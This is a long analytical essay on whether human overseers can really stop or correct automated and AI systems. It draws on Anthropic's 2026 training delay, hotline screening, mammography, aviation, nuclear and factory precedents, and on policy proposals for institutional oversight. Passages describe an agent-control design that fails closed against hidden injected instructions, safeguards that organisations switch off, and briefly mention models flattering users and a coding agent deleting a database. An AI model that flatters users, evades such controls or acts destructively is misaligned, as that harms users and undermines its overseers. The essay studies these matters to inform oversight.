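A month after the filing, Anthropic slowed down on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would slow down only as part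 of industry-wide action, so the delay went further than he expected.

It was a limited step. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company had just raised $117 billion. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, nearly all of them for computing, fall due in the year from 30 September. That averages about $8 billion every six weeks, which the company can pay from the new money, and the computers would still be used. A two-year pause would be harder to afford, because the bills would continue while customers left.

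The effect on the wider race may also be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the company's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the time it waits. The estimate comes from a model of the industry and leaves open whether the example might persuade rivals or legislators to act, but it fits the view that *a* is low for a company acting alone. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevents the theft of the company's AI model or a failure specific to that model.

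The delay also doesn't show that Anthropic's trust works, because the chief executive announced it and argued for it. The trust would be tested if the trustees wanted a pause and he opposed it.

If stopping alone achieves little, companies could agree to stop together, but American competition law is an obstacle. It forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, the Associated Press reported.

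The claim looks difficult to prove, since several executives can say that the industry should slow down without having agreed to anything. But even a weak lawsuit could make a company's lawyers nervous about safety meetings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption to allow such talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about much of this work, because a company can test its own models and publish its methods without an agreement. But a promise to delay a model if a rival does the same is much closer to what the law forbids.

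A good reason not to grant antitrust exemptions freely is that companies allowed to discuss when to release their products could use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or shutting out newcomers. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce enquiry in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A government could avoid the problem by ordering all the companies to stop, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It could also check that they complied, which no company can do for the others. But the US government would face the same question about China that Anthropic faces about its rivals, and no authority can overrule both countries. The Pentagon dispute also suggests that a government with the power to slow AI down may prefer to remove limits on how AI is used.

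A company that can stop on its own will sometimes do so, at least for six weeks and when it has ample funds. Its reluctance to promise a long pause suggests that formal control matters less the more the company stands to lose by stopping. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could make their board's decision too damaging to maintain. A rival's customers, a supplier's contract or an angry government can put the same pressure on a company, even if no one has the right to overrule it.

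These disputes are all American, and they became known because somebody went public or went to court. A board may quietly persuade its chief executive to shelve a model without outsiders ever learning of it, so the cases can't show how often oversight at the top succeeds. None of the directors or trustees had clear evidence that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe. Employees who threatened to resign over the dismissal of a popular leader might have behaved differently if they had seen such evidence.

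## Where have people with real stopping power made a difference?

Some of the best field evidence that people can correct a faulty algorithm comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, the county's call screeners have used software that estimates a child's risk from government records and shows a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends whether to send an investigator. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the software supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

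### The Allegheny County hotline

A technical fault made the software read some entries in families' records as zero, so it often showed too low a score. This created an experiment that nobody could ethically have arranged with real children. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the screeners' decisions on 11,802 referrals with both the score they saw and the score the software should have shown.

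Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of those whose score was correct or too high. The displayed scores were similar in both groups, so the staff must have relied on something other than the score.

If the software scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it labelled an investigation mandatory, and only a supervisor could waive it. The county investigated 66% of the families with this label, so staff set aside about a third of the software's strongest recommendations. Polish job-centre counsellors, by comparison, changed 0.58% of profiles. The county still investigated 57% of the families who had received the label by mistake.

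*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of 14,475 referrals, found the same imbalance after adjusting for the allegations and other features of each case. Families whose score was too low were about 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than families with the same score and no error, while families whose score was too high were only about 4 points less likely. Staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly, because a child's death can lead to a public inquiry.

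Neither study can show how often the screeners were right, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. Some evidence supports their judgment. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct. Many had also done the job before the software arrived, so they had not lost the skill. The second explanation looks weaker because Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners corrected the errors about as well as experienced ones. Time probably mattered too, since a call and its paperwork took 25 to 35 minutes.

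Overrides also posed little threat to the agency's interests. The agency investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced the software, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more. A screener who dismissed a high score freed an investigator for another family.

The screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. For about two and a half years, they made up for many of its effects one family at a time, while nobody repaired the software. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment similarly rejected wrong answers but didn't report that the AI had failed.

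*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that staff also treated Black and white families less unequally than the software alone would have. The result held in a repeat analysis of updated county data.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another US county that followed 4,681 children. For a randomly selected group of the reported families, teams of about five social workers could consult a similar risk score, which they were free to ignore. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the team recorded uncertainty in its notes.

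This trial shows that software can help people, but it did not directly test whether people make software safer, because for legal reasons no group let the software decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in such a group, using assumptions that favoured the software. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with software did slightly better than the software alone would have, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

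### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI helped divide the work. In the second group, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

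A radiologist, not the AI, always decided whether to clear a woman or call her back for more tests, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting with a colleague. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, radiologists were instructed to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the riskier examinations, but the radiologists first read the images without the marks.

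Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though the difference could be due to chance.

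AI support also reduced the radiologists' work. Among the first 80,000 women, they made 1.16 readings per woman with AI and 2.08 without it. The Swedish programme still gave every woman a full reading and reserved the second for those most likely to need it, whereas offices that use AI to save labour often give every case less attention.

Radiologists in the trial could also recall women mistakenly without causing a scandal. Of the first 861 women they recalled in the AI group, 244 had cancer, so about seven in ten recalls were false alarms. These caused the women worry and extra tests, but screening programmes expect them. Caseworkers in a benefits office would be much more willing to override decisions if the office accepted seven mistaken overrides for every three correct ones.

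A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) points out that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with fairly experienced readers. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

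Larger but weaker studies suggest that the benefit extends beyond Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

### AI systems that organisations switched off

Hospitals sometimes abandon AI that doesn't work well enough. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital system, ended a trial of an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' cancers and treatments. The tool's accuracy had levelled off near 80%. If that means one entry in five was wrong, staff would have had to check 1,000 entries to find the 200 errors, which would have used up much of the time the tool saved.

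The people who made the decision could enforce it, and stopping was easy because the tool was still on trial and the registry could carry on without it. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some hospital systems now try to keep that option open by designing a way to switch off an AI tool before they launch it. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that anyone will use the switch once a department depends on the tool.

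### Cockpits and confidential reports

Airlines have worked for much longer on the problem of subordinates who hesitate to challenge a superior. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a landing-gear fault, and ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but too mildly to make him land. United and other airlines then began to train captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them, an approach now called *crew resource management*.

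At many airlines, either pilot can now order a *go-around*, in which the aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. An unnecessary go-around wastes fuel and a few minutes, and airlines commonly promise not to punish pilots for it. Even so, the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, has estimated that crews break off only about 3% of the approaches that fail their airline's own safety criteria. Most of the other 97% end in a normal landing, so pilots probably learn that they can carry on.

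A go-around protects only one aircraft, so pilots also need a way to warn other crews. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash, but the warning never reached TWA.

The American aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend them. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names, and it has received more than two million. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. A similar channel might have exposed the Allegheny fault sooner if screeners had reported odd scores.

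From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person. Better engines, cockpit warnings and air traffic control all contributed, so nobody can say how much of this record is due to training or reporting. Studies of the training mostly show that crews learn and use the techniques, and there is much less evidence on whether it prevents accidents.

The good run ended when an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years. As with Robodebt, there were warnings, but nobody with the power to change the routes had acted on them.

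### Toyota's cord

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line who sees a problem can pull a cord (or, in newer plants, press a button). A team leader comes to help, and the line stops only if they can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. A mistaken pull therefore usually takes a few seconds of the team leader's time, and managers are supposed to thank the worker for it.

A factory in Fremont, California, allows an unusually good before-and-after comparison. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and labour disputes. Toyota and General Motors reopened it together in 1984 under Toyota's methods, and most of the workers they hired had worked there before. A few years later, researchers at MIT counted about 45 defects per 100 cars, the same as at a Toyota plant in Japan and about a third as many as at a General Motors plant in Massachusetts.

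The workers were largely the same people, so the improvement must have come mostly from how the factory ran. But Toyota also brought new training, teamwork and a promise to avoid layoffs, so the comparison can't isolate the cord's effect. The promise may have been essential, since workers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to stop the line.

The cord also works only for faults a worker can see. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled American customers about defects that could make cars accelerate unintentionally. Decisions about what to tell customers were made far above the assembly line, so workers could not stop them by pulling the cord.

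### Nuclear power

In the United States, a licensed operator can shut down a nuclear reactor that seems unsafe, and at many nuclear sites any worker can halt a dangerous job. Federal law forbids employers from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown.

A mistaken shutdown is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses

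1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000

a day. In 1987 the NRC nevertheless closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, and it stayed closed for about two years.

In 2001 the same regulator hesitated. Its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the owner wanted more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the delay.

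American reactors have far fewer unplanned shutdowns than they did in 1980, and none has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. Operators' training and equipment also improved over that period, so this record can't show how much stop-work rights contributed on their own. Davis-Besse does show that an independent inspector with full legal authority can still fail to use it because of the cost.

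### Two people for a nuclear weapon

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons is the only one of these precedents designed mainly to guard against a hostile insider. No American may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each member of a pair must know enough to recognise a forbidden act by the other. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch also normally needs a second centre to agree.

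Suppose one officer in 1,000 would help an enemy. If the military pairs officers at random and their loyalties are independent, both officers would be disloyal in one pair in a million. The risk is much higher if an enemy can choose the pair or if one officer can recruit the other. The military therefore also screens these officers and removes those it considers unreliable, sometimes for little more than a personal crisis.

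Either officer can block a launch by doing nothing. An officer who refuses a valid order can expect at least to lose the job, and even asking about an order can damage a career. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the training and later discharged him. The rule restrains everyone except the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

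There has been no known unauthorised nuclear launch or detonation. In 2007, however, air force crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing from storage. Several people had skipped the checks, each probably assuming that somebody else had done them.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm; sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing.

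Petrov had no formal authority to launch missiles or forbid a launch, but he had real authority because his superiors depended on what he told them. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. They might still have waited for radar to confirm it.

His doubt was also statistically reasonable. If the chance of an attack on any night were 1 in 100,000, and the new system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, about 100 of every 101 alarms would be false, even if the system never missed a real attack.

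Accounts of Petrov's later treatment differ. His commander said the army had noted his correct actions. Petrov said he was praised and promised a reward, then reprimanded for failing to keep the log. He never got the reward, which he blamed on the embarrassment of those responsible for the system. He moved to a less sensitive post and retired early, but denied Western reports that the army had forced him out.

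### Do these cases tell us much about AI?

The record of people who doubted a machine is skewed because those who were right become famous. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching. Like Petrov, an inexperienced officer doubted an uncertain warning, but he was wrong. He assumed the aircraft were American bombers and told the operators not to worry, and the aircraft went on to attack Pearl Harbor.

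The choice of industries can mislead in the same way, because anyone who looks only at Toyota will overestimate what a right to stop work achieves. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig also had the right to stop any job that seemed unsafe. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test gave alarming results, but the crew explained them away and carried on. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people.

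Even a perfect record can hide a substantial risk. If the chance of an unauthorised nuclear launch had been 4.5% a year, the probability of getting through 65 years without one would still have been

0.955⁶⁵ ≈ 5%.

The absence of such a launch therefore can't rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

Failures are easier to predict and recognize in these cases than in AI, though people don't always have more time to catch them. A Toyota worker has about a minute per car, less than the 86 seconds the overworked caseworkers had for each fraud flag, but the worker repeats a familiar task and can usually see when a part doesn't fit. Engineers also know a great deal about how reactors and aircraft fail. The developers of a large AI model can't predict its failures nearly as well, and its wrong answers often look like its right ones.

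These industries could also make money by running without checks. A reactor earns nearly a million dollars a day, and skipping maintenance saves money as long as nothing breaks. They differ from the benefits office in who suffers when something does break. Pilots die in their own crashes, and a nuclear company can lose a plant worth billions. In the benefits office, the cleaner bears the loss, so the caseworker, unlike the pilot, may have no loss of their own to avoid in the inspection game. The precedents therefore fit AI best where its owner bears the losses from its errors, for example when a coding agent deletes its owner's database.

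The two randomised trials mostly avoid the survivorship problem, because the researchers registered them before anyone knew the results. But nobody in either trial was trying to make the radiologists or the social workers fail. The nearest precedent for oversight against a determined opponent is the two-person rule, which protects objects that are kept in guarded buildings and rarely need to be used. An AI system that handles thousands of cases a day can't wait for two screened officers to approve each one, although a few of its most dangerous actions could wait.

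## Is the remedy political and organisational rather than technical?

When Toyota's cord for stopping the production line helped to improve the Fremont factory, the workers also had a promise that the company would avoid layoffs. Engineers can install such a cord, but the promise has to come from the employer. The technology-policy scholar Ben Green thinks governments have asked too much of the person overseeing a system and too little of the people who decide to use it.

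### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and at the Allegheny County hotline.

1. Governments rely on human oversight to make risky algorithms acceptable. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that software makes "solely" by itself, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.
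2. People can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and agencies adopt software that they should have repaired or rejected.
4. The policies also shift blame from the leaders and suppliers who chose the system to the front-line staff who operate it.
5. An agency should therefore have to justify a system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win democratic approval before using it.

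Green calls this last step *institutional oversight*.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, a better safeguard is needed than the judge's discretion.

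In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective was disciplined. Yet the chief himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software's suppliers more responsible than the detective.

Some of Green's argument would hold even if people were excellent overseers. Many critics of police face recognition object to the surveillance itself, which a more accurate system would make easier. Good human checks would not address that objection and might make the system harder to oppose.

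### What an agency would have to do

Under Green's proposal, the benefits office would first ask whether it should use its software in the decision. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far the software can be trusted, given the stakes.

If a decision needs little judgement and the software is trustworthy, the software can do most of the work. If it needs a lot of judgement and the software is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide unless tests show that the software helps them. For example, comparing declared income with tax records needs little judgement, but deciding whether the cleaner meant to deceive anyone needs a lot, so the office might automate the comparison and leave the accusation to a caseworker.

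The office would then have to test the caseworker and the software together. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary volunteers, which are quick and cheap, and then moving on to real caseworkers. The office would have to show that human oversight works, since Green assumes by default that it doesn't. The office would also need a plan for monitoring overrides once the system was running.

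Finally, the office would publish its case and ask for approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval, after a public report and an open meeting, before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the American process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how it has responded.

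### How the argument has held up

Lawmakers still rely heavily on human oversight and describe it vaguely. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of American bills, lists terms such as "meaningful review", "affirmative review" and "significant oversight". Such terms can leave it unclear whether a person makes the decision or only hears the appeal.

Some laws have become more specific since 2022. The EU's AI Act now requires deployers to give overseers authority and support. According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink organises the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Fink also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

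Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms has mostly held up, as the physicians with the failing AI and the programmers faced with hidden defects showed. He listed cognitive forcing among the promising remedies, but it did not help those physicians.

The Allegheny hotline is the main evidence against Green's claim. He mentions it but sets it against research in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse. Together, the studies support a weaker claim, that an agency can't assume its staff will catch errors. That is still enough to justify requiring the agency to test whether they do.

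It is harder to show that human oversight gives people a false sense of security, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without it. Uber's defence in Amsterdam at least shows that a court can accept nominal human review that a later court rejects.

The evidence on blame is also mixed. The Detroit arrest and the Uber crash in Tempe fit Green's account, but the royal commission on Robodebt criticised ministers and very senior officials. A thorough public inquiry can shift blame back to senior people, but few wrong decisions lead to one.

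The Polish case supports Green's demand for evidence better than his demand for a democratic vote. Poland's parliament authorised the profiling of unemployed people in a 2014 law, but the vote alone did not protect them, because counsellors hardly ever corrected a profile. If the ministry had first been required to test whether counsellors would use their right to change a profile, it might have discovered the problem before the system went into use.

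### Looking beyond the reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price also think that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly. The three American law professors disagree about how good algorithms are, so they don't argue for or against automation. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they expect a human and a machine together to have the strengths of both. The combination also creates new weaknesses, such as a clumsy handover of control in an emergency.

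Crootof and colleagues first recommend that a law should state what the human in the loop is there to do. They describe nine possible roles that need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into the system but no power over it. Someone who is really there to absorb the blame needs neither, though they doubt that many designers would admit to wanting such a person.

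Rules that stated the human's role would help the caseworker whose "reject" button does not work. The button would clearly breach a rule that she must be able to correct errors, but if the rules required only "human involvement", her employer could argue that she was involved.

Crootof and colleagues also want regulators to consider the setting and to govern the person, the machine and the organisation as one system. American railway regulations show how detailed such rules can be. Designers of automatic train controls must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, use no more than seven colours in displays, and write down their assumptions about human performance so that others can check them against experience. Rules like these are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues accept that a human in the loop may not be worth the effort outside dangerous industries.

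Regulating only the reviewer and the interface she uses can miss the main problem. Many American states require doctors to consult a database, often through a score called NarxCare, before prescribing opioids and similar drugs. The company behind the score insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's judgement. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A clearer interface would not remove that risk, which comes from the law and the people who enforce it.

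Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals gain much of their expertise by dealing with one another, so oversight depends on relations among the people who use a system, and on their relations with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. A doctor who is unsure may ask a colleague, but a confident score on the screen can make that conversation seem unnecessary. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

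This essay is not a test, but it fits other evidence. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. In discussing what would help, the participants asked for a clear role, insight into the AI, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers.

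Contact with affected people could matter even more. The cleaner knew that his employer had reported three months of wages at once. The caseworker could not see this on her screen, but she would have learned it from a short phone call with him.

Tirole argued that close working relationships can also encourage collusion. Banks says that professionals need to maintain their relationships with one another even when these involve conflict, which is harder to arrange than a regular meeting.

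### The case for design

Designers decide much of how oversight works before any manager gets involved. If the software gives a caseworker no working way to reject a flag, neither a law nor a sympathetic boss can help at that moment.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for finding such gaps early. An organisation uses it to write down who monitors a system, what they can see, what they may change and whom they tell. The researchers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish an overseer's ability to act from the feasibility of the action, which includes the effort it takes and what it costs the business. For example, a caseworker may be allowed to reject flags and know how, but have to fill in four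 pages each time.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) wants to give people more choices than accepting an output or shutting the system down. *Intervenability* means that a person can temporarily change what an automated system does before the system takes over again. For example, the driver of a self-parking car could pause it while children pass, briefly steer it herself, or tell it to keep further from a tree.

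The caseworker could have similar choices. She could pause one flag until the employer replies, correct the wage record and run the check again, or raise the threshold for people with irregular pay. These are smaller steps than declaring the software wrong, so she might find them easier to defend.

Intervening can also teach an overseer how reliable a system is. Herrmann imagines a plant operator who gets a warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare ready and ignores the warning to see whether the pump fails. A benefits office could learn about mistaken flags by continuing to pay a random sample of flagged claimants while it investigates them thoroughly. If users have to intervene repeatedly, Herrmann would replace or reconfigure the AI. Green takes a similar view of software that needs many overrides.

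In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend that an AI agent's model only propose actions, and that separate software control whether they go ahead. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk ones need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones need independent verification. If the source of an instruction is unclear, the system blocks the action by default, which engineers call *failing closed*. This helps against an attacker because a hidden instruction in a document may change what the model proposes without changing the rules that limit it.

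Reversible actions protect people even when the reviewer misses something. Suppose 100 of 1,000 fraud flags are wrong and the caseworkers catch 40 of them. If payments stop at once, 60 innocent people lose their income. If the office gives two weeks' notice and half of the 60 send proof in that time, the number falls to 30. The price is two more weeks of payments to 900 real fraudsters. At €200 a week each, that comes to

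900 × 2 × €200 = €360,000,

if the office never recovers any of it. Now suppose that 500 of the flags are wrong and the other proportions stay the same. The notice period then protects 150 people and costs €200,000. Waiting protects more people at a lower price when the software is worse, so an office that doesn't know its error rate has a good reason to start with a cautious default.

Technical design can also stop a manager from secretly changing the record of past overrides. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a code that the computer calculates from the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes every later code wrong. A manager with full access could recalculate those codes, but would be caught if an outside auditor kept regular copies of the latest code.

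The effect of a log depends on what it records and who reads it. Polish counsellors knew the ministry could see every change they made, which discouraged them from making any. A log that also recorded how long a reviewer spent on each approval, and which overrides a manager reversed, would reveal careless approval as well as dissent.

### How an organisation can switch it off

Somebody in the organisation controls the settings for most of these features. Uber turned off the Volvo's automatic brake while its own software was driving. In the benefits office, an administrator could require a manager's approval before any override takes effect, or shorten the notice period to a day. Kasneci and Kasneci's separation protects the permission rules from the model, but not from a person who has the right to edit them.

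A designer can make such changes harder by requiring two people to approve them or by alerting an outside auditor. The supplier could even lock the settings, but that would give it a power over its customer much like the one the Pentagon treated as a security risk in its dispute with Anthropic. A public office may also have good reasons to change a setting, such as when a safeguard is blocking payments by mistake. A contract or a law therefore has to settle who may switch a safeguard off.

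The table sets out six things that a reviewer needs and what tends to go wrong when only one party supplies them.

| What the reviewer needs | Who can supply it | What can happen if only one acts |
|---|---|---|
| Right to override | Legislature or employer | The law grants the right, but a local manager forbids its use |
| Working means | Designer, with the employer's consent | The designer builds a button, and the employer disconnects it |
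| Time | Employer; a legislature could set a minimum | The employer hires enough staff, then cuts them in the next budget |
| Knowledge | Designer (evidence) and employer (training) | The screen shows the evidence, but nobody has time to read it |
| Protection | Employer and legislature | A manager's promise ends when the manager leaves; a law may help only after she has lost her job |
| Independence | Legislature, or an employer that gives up some control | An outside reviewer is free to object but can't get the data |

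The designer has a leading role in only two rows, means and knowledge. The rest depend mainly on employers and legislatures, which supports the view that the remedy is largely political and organisational. But the designer's role is essential, because time, protection and independence are of little use to a caseworker whose rejection has no effect.

The employer appears in every row and is also the party that most often saves money by withholding what the reviewer needs. A legislature can change that incentive with fines or minimum staffing requirements, but it can't see what happens at each desk, so it needs someone to check.

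### Objections

A public review can turn into a formality. The benefits office would write its own justification, probably with figures from the supplier, and a busy council might approve it in ten minutes. Crootof and colleagues similarly fear that the AI Act's reliance on self-assessment may not prevent the industry from capturing the process.

An agency can also ignore the limits that elected representatives set. New Orleans decided in 2022 that its police could use face recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had spent about two years receiving live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras.

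The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest a partial answer, which is to stop the office and its supplier from choosing or paying the testers. Approval could also expire after two years unless the office published its error and override figures. None of this helps if the majority doesn't care. Many voters have little sympathy for people accused of benefit fraud, and a council could knowingly approve software that often accuses the innocent. People wrongly accused would then need a court or an outright ban to protect them.

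Approval also takes time, and rivals may not wait. If a benefits office keeps a system for five years, a two-month review takes up about 3% of that time, and the office has no competitor. For an AI model that its developer replaces every six months, the same review would take up a third. Evidence about how caseworkers handle one version also may not hold for the next. An agency could get approval for a range of uses in advance and repeat only a short test after each update. An army at war might need an emergency exemption, preferably one that ends automatically. Green wrote about government agencies and didn't explain how anyone would approve a private laboratory's next model while a foreign competitor carried on.

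Another objection is that human overrides can make an accurate system worse. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Green's own evidence partly supports her. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

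Distrust can also be physically dangerous. Crootof and colleagues describe how the captain of the US warship *John S. McCain* stopped trusting a faulty navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. That mode disabled built-in safeguards, which helped cause a fatal collision in 2017.

Institutional oversight can accommodate this objection because it doesn't always require a reviewer. Green would leave most of the decision to the software when it requires little judgement and the software has proved trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. The people affected would still need a way to appeal. An agency that expects adversaries should not remove reviewers just because the software is accurate on average.

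The last objection is that the remedy can be both political and technical. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites Green but stresses that putting a human in the loop involves many technical decisions, and that the arrangement often fails for reasons outside the human's control. Banks also accepts that design features matter.

This objection is largely right, but neither the political nor the technical remedy should always come first, as some arithmetic shows. An error gets corrected only if the reviewer notices it and acts on it, and the system then carries out the reviewer's instruction. In the invented offices below, the share of errors corrected is the product of the rates at which these three steps succeed.

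| | Notices the error | Acts on it | Action takes effect | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened office | 60% | 30% | 95% | 17% |
| with a better screen | 80% | 30% | 95% | 23% |
| with protection from reprisal | 60% | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Badly informed office | 20% | 95% | 95% | 18% |
| with a better screen | 60% | 95% | 95% | 54% |
| with protection from reprisal | 20% | 100% | 95% | 19% |

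Both offices start out correcting about the same share of errors, but protection, an organisational remedy, helps far more where staff are frightened, and a better screen, a technical one, helps far more where they are badly informed. A manager needs to know at what stage errors go uncorrected before choosing a remedy, because preferring either kind on principle would waste money in one of the offices.

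### Testing whether the power is real

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure what share of errors a team catches, but small tests give imprecise answers. If a team catches 16 of 20 planted errors, its true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%.

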